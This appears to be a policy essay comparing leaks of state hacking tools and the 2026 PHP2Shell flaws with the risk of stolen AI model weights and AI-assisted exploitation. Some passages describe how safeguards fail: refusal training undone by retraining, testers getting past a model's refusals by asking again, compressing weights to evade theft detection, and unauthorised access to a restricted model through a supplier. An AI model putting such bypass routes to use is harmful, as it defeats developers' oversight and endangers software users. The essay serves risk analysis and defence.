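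The notes alone were enough for Cisco's engineers to find a flaw that gave an attacker control of 318 models of its network equipment. Cisco warned its customers on 17 March, a researcher published a working exploit in April, and Cisco released fixes in May. For a few weeks its customers were worse off than Windows users had been after 14 April, because the exploit was public and there was no patch. They could protect themselves by switching off Telnet, an outdated way of logging in to such equipment, and no large attack followed.

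The clearest reuse of the CIA's own code was malware that someone had built from the published Hive code, which researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 caught in October 2022. Symantec had connected tools described in Vault 7 to intrusions at 40 targets in 16 countries, but a group active for years before the leak, presumably the CIA itself, carried out those intrusions, so they do not count as harm from the leak.

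The theft harmed the CIA more than the public. An internal review called it the largest data loss in the agency's history. The review also concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the finished versions of the tools, which the CIA had stored more securely. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. A judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

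Vault 7, the WikiLeaks release about CIA hacking tools, is the closest match to the Shadow Brokers' leak, since it involved another American agency and began in the same spring. It did much less harm, most obviously because readers got descriptions of tools instead of tools they could run. The CIA had also designed many of its tools for use against one target at a time, and some required an agent to touch the device, so WikiLeaks could have published all the code without giving anyone what they needed to build a worm.

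### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Exploits can also leak without being made public. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison for stealing eight "cyber-exploit components" and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

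Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reconstructs the thefts from court records. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams, the executive, had legitimate access. He copied the code to a portable drive, took it away, and removed anything that identified him or the company. He made his first sale in April 2022, under the name John Taylor, for about $240,000. By 2025 his contracts were worth more than $4 million in total.

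Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components. It opened an inquiry, had Williams supervise the person running it, and concluded that nobody had breached the network. Williams also learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. He made his last sale, for $500,000, in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the investigation.

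The US Treasury named the buyer as Operation Zero, a company in St Petersburg, and imposed sanctions on it. Officials say the company resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. By the time investigators identified the thief, the tools had been in other hands for up to three years. Investigators never publicly identified who stole the Shadow Brokers' files.

Fewer people get an exploit when it is sold than when it is leaked publicly, but the software's maker may not learn that it needs to fix anything. Williams's contracts generally promised further payments for as long as the exploits worked, so he and the buyer both gained if the flaws stayed unpatched. The Shadow Brokers gave their tools to everyone, including security companies that used them to improve defences.

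Nobody has published a list of victims. The $35 million loss in the Department of Justice's statement was to Williams's employer, and the figure appears to come from his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. Zero Day reports that the judge later ordered him to pay the company and its parent $10 million. His lawyer argued that he had chosen the tools he thought least likely to do harm. Outsiders can't check this claim, because the court records do not specify which tools he sold.

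### Coruna and its successive users

Coruna is a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that its users combine into five complete attacks. The victim only has to open a web page. One exploit takes control of part of the browser, and others get past the restrictions that normally keep a web page from accessing the rest of the phone.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows the kit through three groups of users in 2025. In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it on selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in many hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only certain visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals working from China had put it on many fake financial websites that attacked any vulnerable iPhone, in any location. Their version searched for the passwords to cryptocurrency wallets.

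The evidence suggests that Coruna is at least partly American. Its developers wrote extensive comments in native English. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, who thinks the code very likely came from US government tools. It also quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Kaspersky's *Coruna* shows that one of the exploits is an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian company discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. Russia's security service blamed that campaign on the NSA, but Kaspersky names no country. No government has confirmed commissioning the kit.

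How Coruna got out is less clear. Smalley (2026) writes in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* that Coruna has been "directly tied" to Williams. The link is plausible because he sold Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker who resold some of them, and a suspected Russian group later had the kit. But the Department of Justice's statement does not mention Coruna, and Google calls the route "unclear".

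Someone probably passed on or sold the developers' files for Coruna to the criminals who later used it. The criminals once used a debug version that still contained the developers' internal names for the exploits, and they would be unlikely to get this version by intercepting an ordinary attack. Their source could have been Williams, one of his buyers, or someone nobody has identified. It is also possible that the later groups copied Coruna from an attack, as Buckeye and APT31 apparently did with NSA tools. Some of the criminals' websites were still working when Google published its report, and Kaspersky was able to collect every component from them.

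### Which iPhones were protected

Apple had fixed the flaws that Coruna exploits before Google first saw anyone use the kit, as Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) notes. Every attack has to begin in the browser, and Apple fixed the last of the browser flaws on Google's list in iOS 17.3, on 22 January 2024, so anyone who had installed that version or a later one was safe from Coruna more than a year before Google's first sighting. Coruna also stops if the user is browsing privately or if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables some features for extra security.

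Updated software did not protect every older iPhone, although Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* claims that "devices with updated software were not at risk". An iPhone 6s or 7 cannot run anything newer than iOS 15, and Google recorded Coruna infecting a phone with iOS 15.8.5, which Apple had released in September 2025. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 15.8.7 and iPadOS 15.8.7* (2026) shows that these models received four Coruna-related fixes only on 11 March 2026, eight days after Google's report. Newer iPhones had received the earliest of the four in July 2023. Apple had found two of the flaws itself, and TidBITS (2026) offers the charitable explanation that Apple may not have known that anyone else had discovered them.

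Apple then tried to reach people who had not updated. In late March, it sent warnings to the lock screens of out-of-date phones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Sending Critical Security Alerts to iPhones Running iOS 17* (2026). On 1 April, it offered an update for iOS 18 to more devices. Coruna cannot attack iOS 18, but another leaked kit, DarkSword, can attack some versions of it.

The attacks continued despite all this. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026), two researchers at the advertising security company Confiant, describe an operation that used more than 480 advertising domains between May and November 2026 to send Coruna, DarkSword and related kits to iPhone users in over 47 countries.

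Smalley reports that criminals used Coruna on fake Chinese-language financial websites to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices. She also reports that iVerify found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans by ordinary users, and that criminals using Coruna or DarkSword were responsible for about three-quarters of all the infections it detected. People who ask for a scan may be more worried or more careful than most, so this rate cannot be assumed to hold for all iPhones. Starks (2026) reports in *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* that none of the Coruna or DarkSword victims iVerify saw had received a notification from Apple, which sends them to likely spyware targets.

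At the end of November 2026, WhatsApp announced that within weeks it would require users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update. It did not name the kits, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) gives Coruna and DarkSword as the likely reason. This is an unusual adaptation because WhatsApp is using its popularity to get people to patch software it didn't make, on phones it doesn't own. In 2017, NHS Digital could only ask hospitals to install MS17-010.

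Coruna resembles EternalBlue in that it most endangered people who had not installed an existing patch. It cannot do harm as quickly, because an infected phone does not attack other phones and criminals have to attract each victim to a web page. Its use has expanded over many months, which has given Apple and others time to respond, whereas WannaCry reached much of the world within seven hours.

### The cases side by side

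Of the stolen tools compared here, only EternalBlue is known to have been both freely available and suitable for a worm while many reachable computers were still unpatched. This combination seems to explain the scale of the harm better than the theft does. However, the comparison is biased towards tools whose use became public, because spies who use a stolen exploit quietly may do serious damage that never appears in the last column.

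| Case | Usable code public | Patch before release | Able to spread by itself | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue, 2017 | Yes | Yes, by 31 days | Yes, as part of a worm | Billions of dollars, through WannaCry and NotPetya |
| Conficker, 2008 | Yes, for the flaw it used | Yes, by a few days | Yes | Millions of infected computers, mostly with little damage |
| BlueKeep, 2019 | Yes, but unreliable | Yes, by 115 days | Possible, but no known worm | Crashes and some cryptocurrency mining |
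| Vault 7, 2017 | Little, and none that breaks in | Not for the Cisco flaw | Mostly no | Serious for the CIA; little traced to reuse |
| Williams's exploits, 2022–2025 | No, sold privately | Unknown | Unknown | A loss to his employer; victims unknown |
| Coruna, 2025–2026 | Yes, from live attack sites | Yes, except on some older iPhones | No | More than 42,000 devices in one set of thefts |

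## Patching against attackers who use AI

Administrators had 59 days to install MS17-010 before WannaCry struck. They would probably have much less time to patch a similar flaw today. In October 2026, someone tried to exploit two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, four days before the patch came out. Organisations still take weeks to install most patches. But a short warning does not always lead to damage on the scale of WannaCry, and the PHP attacks did much less harm than many experts had feared.

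### How fast attackers and defenders move

*How Low Can You Go?* (2024), a study by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, covers 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and were exploited by attackers. Attackers were exploiting 97 of them before a patch existed. Of the other 41, they exploited 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Mandiant's widely quoted average of five days from patch to exploitation, down from 63 in 2018 and 2019, isn't typical of these 41 flaws, since attackers took more than a month to exploit 44% of them. The study leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, which are the great majority.

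VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited software flaws, found that almost a third of those it recorded in early 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they became public. Faster patching could not have prevented the first attacks on these flaws.

Defenders are slower than attackers. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. Organisations took about 55 days to patch half of their vulnerable systems, while attackers typically began searching the internet for such flaws after five days.

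If organisations patched at a steady rate that fixed half their machines in 55 days, they would have fixed about 6% by day five and 52% by day 59. A worm released on day five would therefore find almost twice as many vulnerable machines as one released on day 59 and, in a simple model of random scanning, spread almost twice as fast. The 6% figure may be too high, because Verizon found that organisations do little patching in the first month. All these measurements predate the strongest current AI models, so they may overstate how much time defenders have now.

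### Why a patch gives away the flaw

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed, and for open-source software such as PHP, the developers publish the changed lines. An attacker still has to understand what was wrong with the old code, find a way to reach it, and write an exploit that works reliably. In 2017 this took rare skill for a flaw like the one in SMB, and WannaCry's developers relied on the leak instead. If an AI model can do that work, attackers don't need a leak, and defenders' time to install a patch starts running out when it is released.

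In an early study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description of the flaw, but only 7% without it. The sample was small and the model is now very old, but the result shows how much an attacker can gain from disclosure. Newer models also find flaws without a description, so withholding the details probably protects less than it did in 2024.

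AI also makes it easier to adapt an exploit to different versions of the same software. An exploit that works on one version may crash another, which was one of the weaknesses of the public BlueKeep exploit. The security company Wiz, which studied the PHP flaws, wrote that differences between versions used to be an obstacle but "With AI this is no longer a barrier", according to *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a security company's weekly report.

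### How researchers found the PHP flaws

The two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, are mistakes in how the language handles memory shortages and fatal errors. Under the right conditions, each could let someone without a password run code on a web server. They affected every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012.

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of PHP's development, admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that its developers saw the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, when one of them was fixing a different problem. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses, and the team needed a consensus to choose one. Nobody knew how to take over a server through the flaw, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

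On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began to audit PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a way to use the memory flaw to run code on a server. Developers had suspected for about two years that the flaw might be exploitable but hadn't found out how. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) credits Calif's working exploits partly to AI. AI may not deserve all the credit, since PHP's developers were short of time in 2024 and Calif's researchers could presumably concentrate on the attack.

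OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day as Calif, and Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. Three teams had found the flaw within two weeks, after it had been in PHP for about 14 years. The two studies from 2017 estimated the chance of rediscovery at 6% to 20% a year. Calif was working within OpenAI's program, so the teams' searches were not entirely separate. Even so, an agency that kept such a flaw secret today would have less reason to expect that nobody else would find it.

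### The leak and the emergency release

The maintainers had 71 days between the first reports and the public patch. That was longer than Windows administrators had before WannaCry, but only the maintainers and the people they told could use the time. The maintainers planned to give the fix to the largest web hosts first, so that much of the internet would be safe before attackers could study the fix.

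The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online at around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the agreement to keep the flaws secret. The developers published the patch on 21 October.

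That leak cannot explain the earliest known attack. On 17 October, one of Amazon's honeypots recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. More attempts came from other addresses in the hours before the release, which suggests that at least two groups knew about the flaws. Amazon could not tell how the groups had learned of them. Someone may have leaked the details earlier, or another researcher may have found the flaws independently, perhaps also with AI.

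| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the memory flaw | 71 before |
| 17 October | An Amazon honeypot records the first known attempt | 4 before |
| 20 October | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online | 1 before |
| 21 October | PHP's developers release the patch | 0 |
| 24 October | A researcher publishes proof of a successful attack on a honeypot | 3 after |
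| 26 October | The US government lists the flaws as exploited | 5 after |
| 19 November | PHP's developers fix seven more critical flaws | 29 after |

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Unlike the English hospitals that disconnected in 2017, these organisations acted before they knew of any damage.

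### Many attempts and few known victims

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reported large-scale evidence of exploitation on 22 October, though most of it at that point was evidence of attempts. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request that reached the company's honeypots about 16 hours before the patch, but those honeypots only imitated PHP, so nobody could have taken them over.

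Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity published the first convincing evidence of a successful attack on 24 October, from a honeypot running real PHP. Marcus Hutchins, who had activated WannaCry's kill switch nine years earlier, called it the best confirmation he had seen. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October, but only two successes, both from one address. GreyNoise had seen at least six successes by 29 October, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). These numbers don't give a success rate, because many attempts may have reached honeypots that were not vulnerable.

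Dream, another security company, made the most serious allegation, that a suspected Chinese group had used PHP2Shell against firewalls on a network affiliated with the US government. The PHP exploit let the attackers run commands on a firewall but did not give them full control, so they combined it with a Linux flaw. Dream recovered a version of the exploit written for that type of firewall, with separate settings for different versions of the firewall's software. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attack as AI-assisted and puts the number of compromised servers at 25. If Dream is right, a capable group had a reliable, customised exploit within about a week of the patch.

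Most other attackers apparently did not. In the second week, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria wrote that none of the public exploits he could find seemed to work, and that he had seen no evidence of breaches. Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, had working versions but kept them private. Sanabria warned that public code does not reliably show what criminals have, and Dream's report soon partly supported that warning. The episode still resembles BlueKeep more than EternalBlue, because the flaw was public but a reliable exploit was not. By the end of October, AI had not made it easy for everyone to build one.

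Whittaker gives much of the credit to the early distribution of the patch to large hosts, and says that defenders were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. These explanations are difficult to separate, and the websites that went offline were also out of reach during the most dangerous hours. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry faced a real emergency or overreacted. The small number of known victims does not settle the question. Attackers were already using the flaws when the patch appeared, and some of the precautions may have worked. But few attackers seem to have had a working exploit, so the low count does not show that taking sites offline prevented a disaster.

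### How many servers got the PHP patch

Qualys found that owners had patched only 199,000 of roughly 156 million PHP installations, or about 0.13%, within 12 hours of the announcement. Twelve hours is a very short time to patch, and the count may miss some patched servers. Hosting companies often add a security fix to an old version of a program without changing its version number, so a scanner that relies on that number would count those servers as vulnerable. If the largest hosts had installed the fix privately, as Whittaker reports, the true share was probably higher.

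Even so, the number of potential targets was very large. Before WannaCry, at most about 240,000 Windows machines seem to have been open to EternalBlue directly from the internet. Not all PHP installations accept connections from outside or use the settings that the exploits need, but a small fraction of the 156 million would have given a reliable worm as many targets.

Owners who installed the October patch immediately still needed later fixes. Two days after its release, somebody publicly disclosed another flaw that could let attackers run code. PHP's developers were still preparing the fix on 19 November, as Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. They released it that day with fixes for other critical flaws, including one that the original PHP2Shell patch had only partly fixed. Four days later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability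 Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that reopened the route PHP2Shell had used.

Installing MS17-010 in 2017 permanently protected a Windows computer from EternalBlue, but people running PHP had to patch several times in five weeks. When repeated patches are needed, the time to a first patch is a less useful measure, especially if AI continues to find related flaws faster than a small team can repair the underlying code. Automatic updates also become more valuable, because an administrator who has to test and install each patch by hand will fall further behind with each one.

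### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, saying it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including large software companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers got models of similar ability.

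An outside review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), concluded from public evidence that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. If rivals keep to the trend, Anthropic's restriction could have given defenders about seven months before similar exploitation ability became common among leading models. This estimate is rough because one company's progress can change the trend, and attackers may get access later than ordinary customers or steal it sooner.

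A model that is better at exploitation helps attackers a lot, because they can turn a published patch into a working attack faster. It also helps defenders decide what to fix first, because it can prove that a flaw is dangerous. The PHP developers already knew about the memory flaw but did not make it their top priority until researchers showed that it could give attackers control of a server.

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, however, it said that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. This was partly because the work had only just begun, so the figure is not a measure of the program's success, but it shows how much the program depends on the people who write and install patches.

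The PHP Foundation says it and Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026. The foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not that scan, with revealing the full danger of the memory flaw. The scan may have found other problems, but early access to a powerful model evidently did not lead the developers to fix this one before August.

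Between 1 July and mid-October, the foundation's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated others or could not be reproduced. The team uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes each decision and works on every patch. Paying for more maintainers may therefore speed up patching as much as giving them a better model.

The tightest restrictions lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards may stop a casual attacker while letting most customers use the model, but they cannot speed up the patches that defenders did not finish during those two months.

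### Good practice and equipment that nobody can patch

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

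This is plausible, since patches and better password control would have prevented much of the damage in 2017 too. An AI agent that tries stolen passwords at thousands of companies still fails where logging in requires more than a password. But the agency could judge only the attacks it knew about, and the most skilful attackers are the hardest to notice. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe intruders used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent breaches involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. If they are right, AI-assisted attackers have got into organisations with far more security expertise than a typical hospital.

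Good practice is also hardest to follow on old equipment. PHP's developers fixed the October flaws in versions 8.2 to 8.5 and supplied code for repairing 7.4 to 8.1. Owners of anything older had to upgrade, which can break a website written for the old version. Many cannot upgrade, because PHP is built into routers, storage devices and other products whose manufacturers may have stopped issuing updates. Sanabria gives the example of a 12-year-old home router, whose owner may not know that it contains PHP.

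Sanabria considers such devices low risk as long as they are not exposed to networks their owners don't trust. Owners can isolate old devices without waiting for a patch, as English hospitals could have done with their scanners. A company can allow an old machine only the few connections it needs. But doing this well takes time, and the company must first know that the machine exists.

Isolation also depends on the devices that enforce it. The attackers in Dream's report targeted firewalls. *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) identifies these as Palo Alto Networks products apparently running outdated software. An unpatched firewall does not isolate an unpatchable scanner from an attacker who can take over the firewall. Administrators with limited time should therefore patch firewalls and other internet-facing equipment first, and replace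 any that no longer receives updates. An old scanner can often stay in use for years behind an up-to-date firewall.

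## From a stolen exploit to a stolen AI model

The Shadow Brokers gave attackers a fixed set of finished tools, and a single patch protected computers from the most dangerous one. Someone who stole a leading AI model could use it to make new tools. The thief would need the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training.

### What a thief gains

Leading AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND (2024), in a report on securing weights, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, $1 million would buy more than 200 billion tokens.

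A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Companies usually offer their best models only over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and close accounts. They can't do this with a copy on someone else's computers. They also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this, as one of the RAND researchers explains in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Sometimes retraining isn't even needed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking again.

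Stolen weights are less useful for making money or catching up in research. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a thief could not profitably rent the model out, because the original developer has more hardware and could charge less. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. A rival who wants to build the next model needs the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call algorithmic insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who obtained a year's worth of them could therefore train an equally good language model with about a third of the computing power.

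A developer can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents and researchers' heads, and a conversation may be enough to pass one on. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that spies at every skill level could exploit human weaknesses of this kind.

### What else the thief needs

RAND listed only two further requirements, enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

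Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, gives an idea of the computing power needed to run a stolen model. Moonshot AI published its weights in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, and just holding them in memory would require 15 AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. No home computer could hold them, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent the chips. The software is free, and the download page lists the commands for installing it.

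A stolen model would come without such a page, so the first thief would need engineers who could write or adapt software for it, but later users might not. RiskSense turned a difficult NSA exploit into code that WannaCry's developers could copy. Similarly, one capable group could publish stolen weights with everything needed to run them.

The size of the weights also makes them slow to copy out of a data centre, which gives the owner a chance to notice. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers could weaken this protection by compressing the weights by a factor of at least 16.

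It may be easier to steal access to a model than the model itself. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release, although Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through an outside supplier. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 authorised companies could probably use the model, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic can cut off unauthorised users once it identifies them, but it could not cut off someone who had the weights.

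### Arguments from the NSA leak

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the research organisation GovAI treat the Shadow Brokers' release as a natural experiment, because it suddenly gave everyone exploits that only a few states could have written. They infer that the difficulty of writing such exploits is the main obstacle to worms of this kind. An AI model that removed this obstacle would have a similar effect to the leak, but for many flaws instead of a few.

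They tested the idea in a small survey of security experts and forecasters with strong records, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. When respondents supposed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write such an exploit in three months of full-time work, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The survey assumed by default that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards, which also fairly describes a stolen model that someone has published.

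The median forecaster expected AI to reach this level in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. The respondents answered before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

The events of 2017 only partly support their argument. Anyone could download EternalBlue, but according to US prosecutors, the two groups that used it in hugely destructive worms both worked for governments. Most other attackers used it for quieter purposes, such as mining cryptocurrency. Perhaps they lacked the other skills needed to build such a worm, or did not want to destroy things. Halstead and Righetti answer that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when it was easier. But many of those hackers wanted attention or amusement, and today's criminals can earn more from ransomware aimed at chosen victims.

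Other writers use the leak as a warning about secrecy. Fortune (2026) mentions it alongside the views of Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. He says that AI is becoming part of offensive hacking faster than governments can make rules for using and securing it. The NSA failed to keep its tools safe, and a young company may not do better.

Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that past leaks are a poor guide to the threat from AI models. Governments and companies could cope with Edward Snowden's disclosures and the later leaks of state hacking tools, he says, because each was a one-time shock. AI models keep improving, so a defender who responds once will fall behind again. Blank calculates that a response adequate now would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. This in effect assumes that attackers' capabilities double every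 four months while defenders do not improve.

The assumption is too pessimistic, because defenders use AI as well. Blank himself expects models like Mythos to expose flaws that intelligence agencies have exploited for years, so that companies can fix them. He is more convincing about small organisations. A regional hospital or a county water utility gets little from a programme that gives the largest companies early access to a model, and he expects many such organisations to leave their systems unpatched for years.

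### Recall, warning and repair

A developer has little more chance of recalling stolen model weights than the NSA had of recalling its tools. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time: a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, so the authorities could ask cloud companies to look for stolen copies, but this would not work against a government with its own chips.

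An AI company that discovered a theft would at least know which model it had lost and would already have tested what the model could do, whereas the NSA had to worry about an entire library of tools. The company might also recognise its model if it appeared in a public service. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, which the company could try on any suspicious service. The test would not help if the thief used the model privately. Trenchant, the contractor whose executive sold exploits to a Russian broker, took about two and a half years to learn that a foreign broker had one of its components.

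Warning potential victims would be harder for an AI company than it was for the NSA, which could tell Microsoft which flaw to fix. The company couldn't list every flaw a thief would find with its model, but it could run its own copy on the same software. The two copies would probably find many of the same flaws, so the company could give software makers a useful but incomplete list. It might also get less notice than the NSA, which had at least 96 days.

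The greatest difference is that the theft of a model would be harder to repair. One patch was enough against EternalBlue, but a stolen model could find many flaws, and each would need its own patch. The developer also could not update the thief's copy to make it less dangerous.

Defenders, however, could do much more with a model than they could with EternalBlue. The leaked code helped security companies detect attacks and test for missing patches, but it could not repair Windows. A model that finds flaws can also help fix them. If defenders search a program first and get the fixes installed, the thief may find little left to exploit.

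### Exposure from one exploit and from a model

One can compare the two thefts by multiplying the number of flaws, the number of unpatched machines, and the number of days those machines stay unpatched. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 10 million computers run the same program, and someone leaks an exploit for it after the patch is out, as happened with EternalBlue. Over the next 50 days, an average of 2 million computers are unpatched, and after that all of them are patched. The exposure is 2 million × 50, or 100 million machine-days.

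Now suppose a thief's model finds one equally serious flaw every month for a year. Nobody else knows about it at first, so all 10 million computers are vulnerable for 20 days, until the attacks give the flaw away and the program's maker issues a patch. The same 50 days of patching follow. Each flaw therefore causes

10 million × 20 + 2 million × 50 = 300 million machine-days

of exposure, and 12 flaws cause 3.6 billion, or 36 times as much as the leaked exploit.

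Defenders do better if they have an equally capable model before the thief does. Suppose they find nine of the 12 flaws, and patches for those nine are ready by the time the thief starts exploiting the flaws. This removes the 20 days without a patch, but owners still take 50 days to install each patch. If the patches come out early enough for every owner to install them before the theft, the nine flaws cause no exposure.

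| | Exposure in machine-days |
|---|---|
| One leaked exploit | 100 million |
| Stolen model, defenders without one | 3,600 million |
| Defenders find nine flaws first, owners patch late | 1,800 million |
| Defenders find nine flaws first, owners patch in time | 900 million |

Finding the flaws first halves the exposure, and installing the patches in time halves it again. A programme that only gives defenders a powerful model would miss the second reduction. The three flaws that defenders missed still cause nine times the exposure of the leaked exploit, so the result depends heavily on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. The PHP2Shell case suggests that this overlap can be large, since three teams found the same flaw within two weeks.

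An attacker who already controls a computer gains little from another way into it, so 36 times the exposure need not mean 36 times the harm. A spy might also use only one or two of the flaws. But the thief in this example has 12 separate chances to release a worm before any patch exists, and nobody who got EternalBlue from the public release had such a chance.

### Harms without a patch

Some misuses of a stolen model, such as the mass surveillance and bioterrorism on Banerjee's list, do not depend on software flaws. Biology is the hardest case for adaptation, because people cannot be protected overnight the way software can be patched. A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a patch, but scientists must develop and test it, factories must produce it, and people must agree to take it. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's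 genome, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses.

A stolen model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders find and fix the flaws it can exploit, perhaps with better models, but people do not become less vulnerable to a disease because a company has released a better model. Rodriguez suggested to Nevo that newer models soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo replied that this matters for economic competition, but that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to newer ones.

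*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that a lack of practical skill was still an obstacle, and that good advice could not easily remove it. EternalBlue's users faced no comparable obstacle, because a program that works on one computer can be copied to a million others with almost no effort.

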